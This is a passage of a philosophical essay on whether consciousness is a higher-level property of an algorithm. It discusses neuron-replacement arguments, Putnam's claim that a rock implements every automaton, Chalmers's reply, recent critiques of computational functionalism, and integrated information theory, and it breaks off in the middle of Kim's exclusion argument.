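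Some parts of a virtual machine can monitor the others. Suppose a robot learns on its own to sort the internal states that its camera produces into types. Its categories would depend on its history and might have no equivalent in another robot. If asked what seeing red was like, it could only answer that it was like *that*. Sloman and Chrisley suggested that people's conviction that their experiences are private and indescribable has a similar origin. In *Functionalism, Revisionism, and Qualia*, Chrisley and Sloman (2016) accept that qualia exist but propose revising philosophers' beliefs about them. Their account could explain why a machine would insist that it had qualia, but a critic of functionalism will still ask why any of the machine's states should feel like something.

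Sloman thinks the question is badly posed. He wrote in 1992 that the existing concept of consciousness is too muddled for science. Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, argues that ordinary mental concepts are cluster concepts, which cover a mixture of features that can occur separately, and that they presuppose some kind of architecture. He would ask which capacities a fly's architecture supports instead of whether the fly is conscious. This is reasonable for words such as "aware", which people use in many ways. It is less convincing for pain, because whether a fly hurts when it loses a leg seems to have an answer even if nobody knows it.

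### Replacing the brain one neuron at a time

These accounts all leave open the possibility that experience depends on the chemistry of neurons. Chalmers (1995) argues against this in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He defends the principle of organisational invariance, which holds that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious being has exactly the same experiences. A description of a functional organisation lists the system's components and the states each can be in. It also specifies how each component's next state depends on the components' previous states and the system's inputs, and how the outputs depend on these states. It leaves out what the components are made of. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation. Chalmers expects that describing every neuron in the brain would be enough,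 and that a coarser description might be.

Opponents of functionalism had relied on strange examples. Block imagined the population of China organised to work like a brain, and Searle imagined a brain made of water pipes. Both found it absurd that such a system would be conscious. Chalmers replies that it seems just as absurd for a hundred billion neurons to be conscious, and yet they are. To get past this stand-off, he supposes that his opponents are right and works out what would follow:

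1. Suppose that a silicon robot has the same functional organisation as a conscious person but has no experience.
2. Replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that responds to every electrical and chemical signal as the neuron did. Then replace its neighbour, and continue until the whole brain is silicon.
3. The organisation stays the same throughout, so the person says and does the same things at every stage.
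4. There is experience at the start and none at the end. So it either disappears suddenly at one of the replacements or fades gradually.
5. If it disappears suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, can switch off a vivid experience. No known fundamental law of nature has a jump like this.
6. If it fades, there is a stage at which the person is still conscious but has much weaker experiences.

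Chalmers calls the person at this halfway stage Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. The players' bright red uniforms look pale pink to Joe, the crowd is a distant rumble, and his throbbing headache is only a twinge. But Joe tells everyone how bright the uniforms are and complains about the noise. If judgements depend on functional organisation, he also believes what he says. He is rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Joe's experiences never faded and that the robot is conscious too.

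This argument does not show that the robot's experiences are the same as the person's. The robot might see blue where the person sees red, and the people halfway between might see something in between without being badly mistaken. For this case, Chalmers has another thought experiment, which divides the replacements into ten equal stages. Since red and blue look so different, the experience must change noticeably between some two neighbouring stages. Chalmers then gives the person at the earlier stage a backup silicon circuit that does the same job as the tissue due for replacement, with a switch to choose between them. Flipping the switch back and forth would change the person's experience of an apple between red and blue, or at least between red and some clearly different colour. But the rest of the brain receives the same signals either way, so the person would not notice any change.

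Chalmers adds that if such dancing qualia were possible, they might be happening to everyone all the time. The molecules in neurons are constantly changing. Evolution would have kept the functions of neurons fairly stable, but there would have been no selection pressure to stabilise properties that don't affect function.

Chalmers says these are arguments about what is plausible, not proofs. Even if they succeed, they show only that in our world the right organisation always comes with experience, not that the organisation is the experience. He calls this view nonreductive functionalism. It is compatible with some forms of dualism, so it leaves the evolutionary puzzle unsolved.

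### Could Joe be wrong about his own experience?

According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block has argued that computational theories neglect a serious possibility that consciousness depends on the non-computational biological processes underlying the brain's computations. If so, replacing neurons with chips would preserve the computation but remove something that experience needs. Anyone who holds this view has to explain what happens to Joe's experience when his neurons are replaced.

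Searle thought that Joe would know. In his version, a patient who is going blind wants to cry out that he can't see anything, but hears his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's brain could correspond to the patient's horror. The remaining neurons are doing what they would have done anyway, and Searle would hardly say that the chips have the new beliefs. The patient could be horrified only if his beliefs were independent of everything happening in his brain.

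A more promising response is to accept that Joe would be mistaken but deny that this is so strange. Some people with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's is working as well as anyone's. But Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports Block's 2023 objection that the processes Joe uses to judge his own experience are going badly wrong, so in a natural sense they are impaired. Chalmers counts them as healthy because they have the same functional organisation as a normal person's, but his opponents deny that functional organisation is enough to show this. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers needs firmer support for this assumption, though he thinks someone may well find it.

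Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, raises a similar doubt about the switch, since he sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real change in experience. The design of the experiment supports him, because the two circuits send the same signals to whatever parts of the brain do the introspecting. Chalmers says he would report a constant red if he underwent the experiment. His opponents would predict the same report, so the experiment could not decide between them. Dietrich (1998) argues that the dancing qualia argument has a gap that cannot be closed. Chalmers originally considered it the stronger of his two arguments, but according to Mogensen he now prefers the fading qualia argument.

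Mogensen's own reply does not require Joe to be wrong about anything. Suppose that each experience is a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is occurring in a brain. Mogensen compares this to gradually replacing the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point there is no definite answer to whether it is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, there may be no definite answer to whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but he definitely has no other, so he is not a clearly conscious person who sees pale pink.

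Some philosophers think that a vague word always has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. On their view, the experience would have to stop suddenly. Mogensen also answers them, by imagining someone who writes a sentence about bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time. The writing grows fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. Joe's experience might likewise represent the same bright uniforms until it stops.

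This reply depends on two disputed assumptions. The first is that consciousness can have borderline cases, which Chalmers and many other philosophers find hard to accept. Mogensen points out that humans evolved from single-celled organisms by small steps, and finds it incredible that consciousness began at a sharp boundary. The second is that a part of the brain's activity is conscious only because it belongs to the whole pattern. Otherwise a surgeon could replace all the neurons for vision first, leaving Joe clearly conscious of the noise and clearly blind, but still praising the uniforms. Mogensen shows that someone who already believes that experience requires a brain can keep that belief without absurdity, but his reply gives no one else a reason to adopt it.

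In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) questions whether the replacement could happen. Neurons do much more than send electrical pulses. They respond to gases such as nitric oxide, which spread through the surrounding tissue, and to molecules that also take part in the cell's energy supply. Other brain cells, called astrocytes, help regulate the connections between neurons. A chip with the same function as a neuron would have to reproduce all the effects that matter, fast enough and in the same tiny space, and perhaps only something very like a neuron could do this.

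Chalmers's principle survives this objection, as Cao recognises, because it covers only systems with the same organisation. If no silicon system could have that organisation, the principle does not apply to silicon systems. But on Cao's argument, the organisation includes the behaviour of gases and energy-carrying molecules, which puts it at a much less abstract level than a strategy that the same program could follow on any make of computer.

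### Which level is it?

Chips that copied every neuron's function would also preserve all higher-level organisation, including Hofstadter's symbols, Dennett's coalitions and Sloman's architecture. The replacement argument therefore can't show which of these levels matters. To show that, we would need cases where one level changes while another stays the same.

Learned skills may be such a case. In *Levels of Consciousness*, the computer scientist Robert Kowalski discusses consciousness as awareness of what one is doing and why. His example is a passenger on the London Underground whose goal is to get help in an emergency. The passenger believes that smoke means fire, that a fire is an emergency, and that pressing the alarm button alerts the driver, who will help. On seeing smoke, the passenger reasons forward to conclude that there is an emergency, then backward from the goal of getting help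 to pressing the button.

Someone could do this reasoning in advance and keep only the results, as rules such as "if there is smoke, press the button". Programmers call a similar process compiling, which turns a program that people can easily read and change into one that the machine can run quickly. Kowalski identifies conscious behaviour with reasoning from goals and beliefs, and unconscious behaviour with running the compiled rules. He thinks a person who practises typing or driving is gradually compiling the skill. His account uses two algorithms to explain the automatic quality of practised skills, which Penrose had taken as a sign that conscious thought is not algorithmic.

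Kowalski says that the passenger's outward behaviour is the same either way, but this holds only while everything works. If the button is broken, a passenger with only the compiled rules may not realise that help isn't coming, because getting help is not part of the rules. A passenger who remembers the goal can look for another way to reach the driver. Evidence that people become less able to explain and adapt a skill as it becomes automatic would therefore support Kowalski's account, but only as an account of the awareness of what one is doing and why. A pianist who no longer thinks about fingering still hears the music, and a stubbed toe hurts without any reasoning about goals.

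In *Consciousness and the Computational Mind* (1987), the linguist Ray Jackendoff proposed that experience belongs to a lower, intermediate level of representation, between raw sensory input and the abstract representations that the brain uses for tasks such as recognising objects. Someone looking at a cup sees its surfaces from where they are sitting. They are not aware of the separate patterns of light on their two retinas, and they do not experience the cup's shape independently of any point of view, although the brain needs some such information to recognise the cup from behind. Jackendoff also thinks that people are conscious of the sounds of words, whether spoken aloud or in the head, but process their meaning unconsciously.

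This almost reverses Kowalski's order, since Jackendoff holds that the most abstract thinking is unconscious. But they mean different things by "level". Kowalski compares two programs that do the same job, while Jackendoff distinguishes stages of processing that each use a different kind of information. We can describe any of Jackendoff's stages as a computation or as neurons firing. Experience could therefore belong to an intermediate stage of perception and still be more abstract than the neurons that implement that stage.

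Jackendoff's theory predicts that experience should change when the intermediate representation changes, but not when only more abstract ones do. Having a word on the tip of one's tongue seems to fit this prediction, because the speaker has the meaning but not the sound, and mostly experiences a gap. Ambiguous sentences are harder for his theory to explain. "Visiting relatives can be boring" sounds the same whether the relatives are guests or hosts, but many people feel that something changes when they notice the second meaning. In *Syntactic Structures and the Conscious Awareness of Language Experience*, Marchi and Romano argue that the sounds of language alone cannot account for this kind of consciousness, and that syntax, the system that organises words into phrases, helps to determine it. If they are right, the conscious level is at least partly more abstract than Jackendoff supposed.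 Brain recordings could also test his theory, for example by showing whether activity at the intermediate stages of vision follows what people report seeing when the picture stays the same.

Chalmers's commentary on Penrose, *Computing the thinkable* (1990), gives two examples of how an algorithm's steps could lie below the level of conscious thought. One is an artificial neural network, in which exact rules determine how each simple unit responds to the others, but a single unit often doesn't represent anything that anyone could name. The meanings belong to patterns across many units, and there may be no simple rules for how one pattern follows another.

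Chalmers's other example was a program by Melanie Mitchell and Hofstadter that solves puzzles about strings of letters. For instance, if *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *xyz* change to? The obvious rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but nothing comes after *z*. One elegant answer is *wyz*, which treats the end of the alphabet as a mirror image of the beginning and moves the first letter back instead of the last letter forward. In the program, many small agents look for relations between letters and compete to build a description of the puzzle. Chalmers compared the program's insights to a mathematician's. He thought its high-level behaviour did not look algorithmic, even though it came entirely from computation.

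If the brain works like this, a conscious thought could be a higher-level property of an algorithm without being one of its steps. Kowalski's account would gain support if rules about goals and beliefs were enough to predict what people think next, including their mistakes. If such rules kept failing in ways that only a model of the underlying units could explain, that would favour Chalmers's suggestion. Introspection can't settle this, because people aren't aware of what individual neurons are doing.

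## Are the levels in the machine or only in our description of it?

Hofstadter's symbols, Dennett's virtual machine and Sloman's architecture can explain consciousness only if brains really have them. Some philosophers think that no physical object has a computational level of its own, and that people read programs into objects. If they are right, experience can't be a property of an algorithm, because someone would already have to be conscious to interpret the brain as running one. It would also be hard to explain how natural selection could favour one algorithm over another, since selection was shaping brains long before anyone could interpret them.

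### Searle's argument about syntax

In 1980 Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling symbols he doesn't understand. Searle concluded that syntax, the formal handling of symbols, is not enough for meaning. Searle (1990) went further in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* and argued that even the syntax is not in the machine.

Searle compared computers with carburettors. A carburettor can be brass or steel, because anything that has the right physical effect on fuel and air is a carburettor. But on the textbook definition, anything is a computer if someone can assign 0s and 1s to its states in the right order. Four volts counts as a 1 only because engineers have agreed that it does. Similarly, a rock shaped like a chair functions as a chair only for people who use it as one. Searle therefore thought that nobody could discover that the brain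 is a computer in the way that people discovered that the heart is a pump.

By this definition computers are everywhere. In The New York Review of Books, Searle described the window in front of him as a very simple computer, in which open is 1 and closed is 0. He also claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same form as the program. By the same reasoning, a big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs.

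Searle accepted that a stricter definition might exclude the wall, for example by requiring the right causal relations between the program's states. He didn't think this would help, because a physical state would still be computational only relative to someone who gave it that role. He applied the same point to levels. Suppose a computer multiplies six by eight by repeated addition, and adds by manipulating 0s and 1s. Computer scientists admit that nothing in the circuit corresponds directly to multiplication, but they believe that the 0s and 1s are really there. Searle replied that the 0s and 1s need an interpreter just as much as the multiplication does, and that without one there is only an electronic circuit, with no separate program level.

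Yet Searle did believe that consciousness is a higher-level property. In a letter to The New York Review of Books about evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith's review of Penrose's book, he wrote that consciousness is a higher-level feature of the brain in the same sense that solidity is of a table. No single molecule is solid, but together the molecules make the table solid, and it will hold up a plate whether or not anyone describes it.

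In Searle's view, neurons cause consciousness in a similar way, and other materials could too if they had equivalent causal powers. Aeroplanes can fly without feathers, but they must overcome gravity. Searle held that running the right program does not supply the powers needed for consciousness. He imagined a computer made of old beer cans, wires and windmills that copied the pattern of activity in a brain on cocaine, with ping-pong balls in place of the neurotransmitter norepinephrine. He was sure that no neurobiologist would expect the beer cans to feel high.

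Searle accepts that experience is a higher-level property of the brain but denies that it is a higher-level property of an algorithm. Maynard Smith asked what consciousness could depend on if it depended neither on what the units were made of nor on how they were arranged. As an evolutionary biologist, he thought that there were once no conscious organisms and now there are some, and he wanted to know what had happened in between. Searle appeals to causal powers but doesn't identify them, so a biologist has no trait whose history can be traced.

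Maynard Smith also denied that something is a computer just because people can describe it in computational terms. A computer can simulate digestion or the weather, but nobody can use a digestive tract to simulate the weather. Searle allowed that researchers might discover a pattern of events in the brain with the same form as a running program. That may be all a functionalist needs, provided the events cause one another in the right way. Whether to call the pattern "computation" is then largely a question of wording. But the functionalist would have a problem if every object had every such pattern, which Putnam tried to prove.

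### A rock that runs a program

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof, which Putnam published in 1988, before criticising it. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. One of the simplest has two states, A and B, and always goes from A to B and from B to A. Putnam's method makes a rock "run" this program as follows:

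1. Watch the rock from 12:00 to 12:04. Let s<sub>1</sub> stand for all the exact physical conditions that the rock passes through in the first minute, s<sub>2</sub> for those in the second, and so on up to s<sub>4</sub>.
2. Assume that the rock is never in exactly the same condition twice. Putnam thought this was true of ordinary objects because radiation from their surroundings keeps changing them. The four states therefore don't overlap.
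3. Define a new physical state, *a*, as "s<sub>1</sub> or s<sub>3</sub>", and another, *b*, as "s<sub>2</sub> or s<sub>4</sub>".
4. Let *a* count as A and *b* as B. The rock now goes through A, B, A, B, exactly as the program requires.

Other labels turn the same four minutes into a different program, such as one for a simple traffic light:

| Minute beginning | Rock's state | Two-state program | Traffic light |
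|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s<sub>1</sub> | A | red |
| 12:01 | s<sub>2</sub> | B | green |
| 12:02 | s<sub>3</sub> | A | amber |
| 12:03 | s<sub>4</sub> | B | red |

A longer list of labels would do the same for any finite-state automaton without inputs, however complicated. If running the right program is enough for consciousness, the rock is conscious. Putnam concluded that computational functionalism could not be the foundation of a theory of mind.

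Chalmers didn't rely on the objection that "s<sub>1</sub> or s<sub>3</sub>" is not a real physical state, because he saw no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it.

Putnam admitted that a rock can't run a program that takes inputs and gives outputs, because it doesn't respond to inputs in the right way. But he argued that any system with the right responses runs every program that would produce them. Chalmers describes two programs that each take in a number. One prints 0 every time. The other works out whether the number is prime, then prints 0 either way. By Putnam's argument, anything that runs the first program also runs the second.

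This would also undermine the functionalist's suggestion that selection favoured a conscious algorithm for its efficiency. If a brain's behaviour determined which algorithms it was running, two brains that behaved alike would always be running the same ones, so selection could not favour one algorithm over another that produced the same behaviour.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers answers that a system implementing a program must also make the right transitions in circumstances that didn't occur, a test that a printed record of a chess game fails. A system that implements the two-state program would go from A to B however it came to be in A. Putnam's rock doesn't meet this condition, because if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock might have entered a state that Putnam hadn't matched to either A or B.

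Most programs also have states that a particular run never reaches. Suppose this program has two more states, C and D, and goes from C to D and from D to C. The rock's labels cover only A and B, so they don't specify what the rock would do in C. Putnam has matched the rock to the record of one run, which is much easier than matching it to the program.

Chalmers then shows that Putnam could repair the argument. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which is any part that reliably goes through a series of different states, and a dial, which is any part that stays in whatever position it is put. Let the clock's successive states count as A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and as C, D, C, D when it is at 2. The rock now satisfies every rule in the program, including the rules for C and D, because it would have followed those if the dial had been at 2. He proves that anything with a clock and a dial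 can implement every finite-state automaton that takes no inputs.

He takes this to show that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. Without inputs, their states can only follow a fixed sequence that eventually repeats. Inputs let the sequence branch, but they don't solve the problem. If a system keeps a record of every input, suitable labels will make it implement any finite-state automaton with the right inputs and outputs. Two people who behaved alike would then implement the same automata if each carried a video camera and a dial.

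Chalmers's solution is to give the states some internal structure. He introduces the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a vector, or ordered list of parts:

*[S<sub>1</sub>, S<sub>2</sub>, …, S<sub>n</sub>]*

Each part of the automaton can take several values, and its own rule determines its next value from the current values of the parts and the inputs. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each part. The system must also follow these rules for every combination of values and inputs, including combinations that never occur.

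A small example shows how much harder this is to satisfy. Take an automaton with two parts, X and Y, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step X takes Y's old value, and Y takes X's old value. If an input arrives, Y takes the opposite of X's old value instead. These are all the transitions:

| Present state [X, Y] | Next state without input | Next state with input |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [1, 0] | [1, 1] |
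| [1, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] |
| [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] |
| [1, 1] | [1, 1] | [1, 0] |

If the automaton starts at [0, 1] and receives no input, it alternates between [0, 1] and [1, 0]. If we call the first state A and the second B, this is the familiar sequence A, B, A, B. We can treat the left half of the rock as X and the right half as Y. If we count the left half as 0 in the first minute, 1 in the second, 0 in the third and 1 in the fourth, and the right half as the opposite, the labels fit everything that happened.

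Suppose that the left half had been in its 12:00 condition while the right half was in its 12:01 condition. Both would count as 0, so the automaton should stay at [0, 0]. But the left half of the rock doesn't copy the right half. It would probably go on much as it did after 12:00, towards a condition that counts as 1. Or suppose that a tap on the rock is the input. A tap at 12:00 should lead to [1, 1], but the labels don't make that happen. The rock went through only two of the eight transitions in its four minutes, and there is no reason to expect it to follow the other six. Two memory cells wired to copy each other in the right way would follow all eight.

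An automaton detailed enough to describe a brain would have an enormous number of parts and combinations, and very few physical systems could implement it. Chalmers concludes that implementation is objective. Observers can choose which of a system's computations to describe, but not which ones it carries out. Searle's wall does not run WordStar, because its molecules don't affect one another in the way the program requires.

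The higher-level view therefore survives Putnam's argument only if a level must consist of parts that really affect one another, and matching labels are not enough. We can then also distinguish between algorithms that have the same outputs. If someone interrupted bubble sort and merge sort halfway through and swapped two items, the two programs would often respond differently.

### What the reply leaves unproved

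Chalmers knew that his definition still admitted some false implementations. One example is a system with three parts, each of which records the complete state of all three at every step. With suitable labels, it could count as implementing any automaton with three parts. But the records would triple in length at each step, reaching about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times their original length after 100 steps, so the system would soon be too big to fit in the universe. Chalmers still wanted to exclude it in principle, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he left the details for later. Curtis Brown suggests that combinatorial-state automata without inputs also have trivial implementations, very similar to those Chalmers introduced such automata to avoid.

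The definition may also be too strict. Computers often move data around in memory, so a part of a running program may have no fixed region of its own. This matters for anyone who thinks, like Dennett or Sloman, that the mind is a virtual machine. Chalmers suggested that the computer might strictly implement a more complex automaton that includes the data's locations, and that we could then relate it mathematically to the simpler one.

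A more troubling objection is that experience doesn't seem to depend on what would have happened. Suppose someone lies in the dark listening to a song, and a surgeon cuts a connection in her brain that would have carried signals only if a light had come on. For the rest of the song, every neuron fires exactly as it would have without the cut. But her brain no longer satisfies all the same conditions, so on Chalmers's account it now implements a different automaton. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that blocking an idle connection could not plausibly change or remove anyone's experience. Chalmers acknowledged the argument but said it needed separate treatment.

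A functionalist can reply that a small change to the computation need not affect experience, but the surgeon could keep cutting idle connections until the brain could do only what it was going to do during that song. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) relies on a weaker claim than Putnam's: over a limited time, every open physical system goes through the sequence of states of a given automaton running a given program. If experience depended only on the sequence that actually occurs, that weaker claim would be enough to imply that a rock is conscious. So functionalists have to insist that unused possibilities matter to experience, however odd this seems. Natural selection, by contrast, can easily favour a brain for what it would do in other circumstances, because an idle connection may save an animal's life the next time a light comes on.

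The reply also allows one brain to implement many automata at once, at different levels of detail. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir considers whether one system might therefore have several minds. Chalmers accepts that a powerful computer running two suitable programs could have two minds, and suggests that a mind belongs to a system together with one of its automata. This is reasonable for two separate programs but harder to accept for a single brain, which might implement one automaton made of neurons and another made of Hofstadter's symbols. Both levels could be real, and we could not tell from Chalmers's definition which was conscious.

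It also doesn't show that any of them is. Chalmers called the account of implementation the easy half of the story. The harder half is showing that minds arise from causal organisation at all, which he tried to do with the argument about replacing neurons.

### Does computation need a mapmaker?

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, gives a new version of Searle's objection. Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that a circuit can settle into stable states without anyone's help, as when a transistor holds at five volts. What needs a person, he argues, is "alphabetization", the assignment of those states to a fixed set of symbols. He calls the person who does this a mapmaker. His argument runs roughly as follows:

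1. A physical process is a computation only if a mapmaker has assigned its states to a finite set of meaningful symbols.
2. A mapmaker needs concepts to do this, and concepts come from experience. The concept of red, for example, comes from experiences of red.
3. So there can be no computation unless someone is already conscious.
4. So computation cannot be what produces consciousness.

Lerchner supports (1) with a case like Putnam's. One sequence of voltages might represent a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of share prices, depending on the key someone uses to read it. Nothing in the voltages makes one reading more correct than the others. He also distinguishes simulating a process from instantiating it, which means physically reproducing it. A graphics chip can simulate photosynthesis accurately without making glucose. He doesn't think that only living things can be conscious,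 but he holds that a conscious machine would be conscious because of its physical makeup, not its program.

Step (2) assumes much of what is in dispute. A program can sort pictures by colour and group the red ones together, but Lerchner says that it has no concept of red because no experience lies behind the grouping. A functionalist would ask why the right kind of grouping could not be part of what experience is. The argument also moves from describing a computation to carrying one out. Even if a description needs someone to make it, the process described may not, just as a mountain can exist without a mapmaker.

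Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, develop this second reply. They accept that labels such as "melody" and "share price" depend on an observer, and that no theory of consciousness can rest on them. They then set two conditions for any computational property on which consciousness might depend:

1. **System-intrinsic instantiation.** It must be possible to specify the property without an observer's labels, and renaming the system's variables must leave it unchanged. In the same way, a triangle on a graph keeps its angles if someone swaps the names of the axes.
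2. **Causal-dynamical organisation under intervention.** The system's variables must constrain one another, so that changing one alters what later happens to the others. This organisation must also show in how the system would respond if someone intervened.

A strip made of two metals bends as it warms, however anyone describes it, so it meets the first condition. It fails the second, at least on a simple description, because it has only one variable. A lookup table also fails the second condition, because its entries don't affect one another, even if it lists the right response to every input. A recording of a brain's activity fails too, because changing one moment of the recording wouldn't change the next the way it would in the brain.

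By contrast, some simple artificial neural networks meet both conditions. In a Hopfield network, the units influence one another until the whole network settles into one of several stored patterns. The network returns to that pattern after a small disturbance, but a larger one can push it into a different pattern. Ma and Kanai don't suggest that such a network is conscious, because their conditions are necessary for a computational account of consciousness but not sufficient.

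Against Lerchner, they argue that identifying a state by what it does differs from labeling it. Anyone who claims that X copies Y is predicting what will happen if someone changes Y alone, and an experiment could prove that prediction false. A label can't be wrong about the system, because swapping the names 0 and 1 throughout the X and Y automaton, and rewriting the rules to match, doesn't change any predictions.

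The same reasoning answers one of Lerchner's examples. He points out that a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event that a computational description ignores, and infers that the computation follows the mapmaker's rules instead of the physics. But if the next transistor responds the same way to both voltages, the circuit itself treats them alike. Drawing on Piccinini's work, Ma and Kanai argue that the names "0" and "1" are arbitrary, but how a mechanism processes voltages can determine which ones belong together.

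Ma and Kanai concede that scientists have to choose a system's boundary, the variables that describe it and the ways to intervene on it. Once these are fixed, a measure of causal structure can identify the level of detail at which that structure is greatest. But different measures may give different levels, and the choice of measure depends on what one takes consciousness to be. Ma and Kanai think evidence can guide all these choices, since a bad choice leads to false predictions. This makes the levels less dependent on the observer than Searle thought, but it doesn't give us a way to find the right level without a theory of consciousness.

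Ma and Kanai also show how hard it is to establish that a meaningful level is really in a system. Their example is Beautiful Loop, a theory that explains consciousness in terms of a model of the world that the brain constantly revises. The theory describes the brain or machine as having beliefs. In a computer built on these lines, voltages would change whatever anyone called them, but it is much less clear that the beliefs would belong to the computer and not just to the theorist's description of it. They regard this as an open question, and the same question applies to Hofstadter's symbols. His account would gain support if researchers activated the pattern for "dog" in someone's brain using several different sets of neurons and found that the same thoughts followed.

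A higher-level view can withstand Lerchner's argument if it rests on organisation that interventions could reveal. The comparison with photosynthesis is a separate challenge. Glucose consists of particular atoms, so no simulation can produce it without the chemistry. Experience might also need particular chemistry, or only a certain organisation. Ma and Kanai say that the example can't show which is true, and their own conditions can't either.

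### Life and the choice of grain

According to Lerchner, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness may depend on the biological processes that keep an organism alive. Searle had already called his own view biological naturalism, but he left open which of the brain's causal powers mattered. In his version, Seth points to processes such as metabolism and self-maintenance. A living cell constantly repairs itself and replaces its own parts, while an ordinary computer chip does neither, whatever program it runs.

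A biological naturalist can raise this objection while accepting that brains compute. They can even accept Chalmers's whole account of implementation and still say that implementing the right automaton is not enough for consciousness. Ma and Kanai mention two related ideas. Geoffrey Hinton has suggested that some computations may be tied to the particular piece of hardware that carries them out. Johannes Kleiner and Tim Ludwig argue that if consciousness affects how a system changes over time, digital chips cannot be conscious, because engineers design and test them to suppress any departure from the program.

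If Seth is right, experience could still be a higher-level property. No single molecule in a cell is alive, and the cell maintains itself through many molecules working together. But experience would be a higher-level property of a living body, and a program could not carry it from one kind of computer to another. The evidence doesn't yet show whether life or information processing is responsible for consciousness, because every creature that people confidently regard as conscious is alive and processes information. Staying alive is an advantage, but as with Block's access consciousness, that alone does not show that experience helps a creature stay alive.

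*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a later report that Seth co-wrote, treats the whole dispute as one about grain. It distinguishes five levels on which experience might depend: behaviour, computation, a system's intrinsic causal structure, the living organism, and the organism together with its environment. The report uses a statistical model to estimate how likely it is that today's large language models have the capacity for consciousness. The estimates range from below 1% to roughly 80%, depending on how one reads the evidence and which level one thinks matters. They are illustrations, not measurements, but they show that people could agree on much of what a system does and still disagree almost completely about whether it is conscious.

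The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a rule for choosing the grain. It identifies consciousness with a system's integrated cause-effect structure, which is roughly the way its parts constrain its past and future states, insofar as this would be lost if the system were divided. Under the theory's exclusion postulate, only the grain at which this structure is greatest counts. If groups of neurons constrain one another more strongly than single neurons do, experience belongs to the level of the groups. A coarse level can therefore be the conscious one, though researchers dispute whether it can have more causal power than the finer levels beneath it, which is called causal emergence.

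Integrated information theory doesn't seem to support the view that consciousness is a higher-level property of an algorithm. Tononi and Koch have used it to argue that an ordinary digital computer would experience almost nothing even if it ran a faithful simulation of a human brain. In a brain, one neuron affects another through a physical connection. A typical computer simulation represents the two neurons as numbers in memory, which don't act on each other directly. A processor fetches the first number, does some arithmetic and stores a new value for the second. The theory applies to the physical causes inside the chip, and these have much the same layout whether the computer is simulating a brain or a thunderstorm.

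By Chalmers's definition, in contrast, the computer implements the brain's automaton if each simulated neuron has its own place in memory and changing one number would change the others in the right way, even though every change passes through the same processor. Both sides deny that a rock is conscious, and both define the relevant structure by what would happen if something changed. They disagree about whether an indirect causal route is as good as a direct one.

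According to Tononi's theory, experience can be a higher-level property of a physical network but not of the algorithm it runs. A brain and a computer could behave the same way and even run the same algorithm, while only the brain had experience. Selection might still have favoured highly integrated brains, but only if they worked faster, used less energy or were easier to evolve than the alternatives.

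## Can a higher-level property cause anything that selection could favour?

In *I Am a Strange Loop*, Hofstadter imagines a computer made of dominoes. Each domino has a spring that can stand it up again after it falls, and signals control when the dominoes fall and rise, so the machine can do simple calculations. Someone sets it to find out whether 641 is prime, and one stretch of dominoes will fall only if the machine finds a number that divides 641. In Maden's retelling (*Do Neurons Push Thoughts Around?*, 2025), an onlooker who knows nothing about the calculation points to a domino in this stretch and asks why it never falls. One answer is that the domino before it never falls, which is true but raises the same question about that domino, and a much better answer is that 641 is prime.

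Hofstadter concluded that the primality of 641 plays a causal role in a physical system, although it is not a physical force. He wanted to say the same of thoughts, which he placed at the level of the mind, above neurons and symbols. If he is right, a functionalist can say that a higher-level property has effects, and selection could favour the property for those effects.

Nenu objects that numbers are timeless, so nothing in mathematics pushes anything around. People often confuse reasons with causes, as when they say that a joke's funniness caused a laugh. *Going loopy over consciousness*, a review in Physics World, accepts the domino argument but criticises Hofstadter for later disowning it by saying that consciousness cannot push matter around because physical law is enough to determine what matter does. The review replies that physical laws don't push anything either, since they are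 only predictions and explanations.

A small change to the example avoids the problem about timeless numbers. Although nobody could have made 641 divisible by 2, they could have entered 640 instead, and the domino would have fallen. The candidate cause is therefore the machine's state of having a prime number entered in it. Many different arrangements of dominoes have this property, one for each prime. It is a higher-level property of a physical object, and we can ask whether it does anything the individual dominoes don't already do.

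### Kim's exclusion argument

On the face of it, many large things depend entirely on their small parts and also have distinctive effects of their own, as Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, points out. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that it is very hard to believe both. Suppose someone burns a finger and pulls their hand away. Call the pain M, and call the neural activity that realises it on this occasion P. Kim's argument, which he set out most fully in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), runs roughly as follows:

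1. M depends on P. Whenever P occurs, M occurs too.
2. M is not the same property as P, because a creature with a different brain could have M without P.
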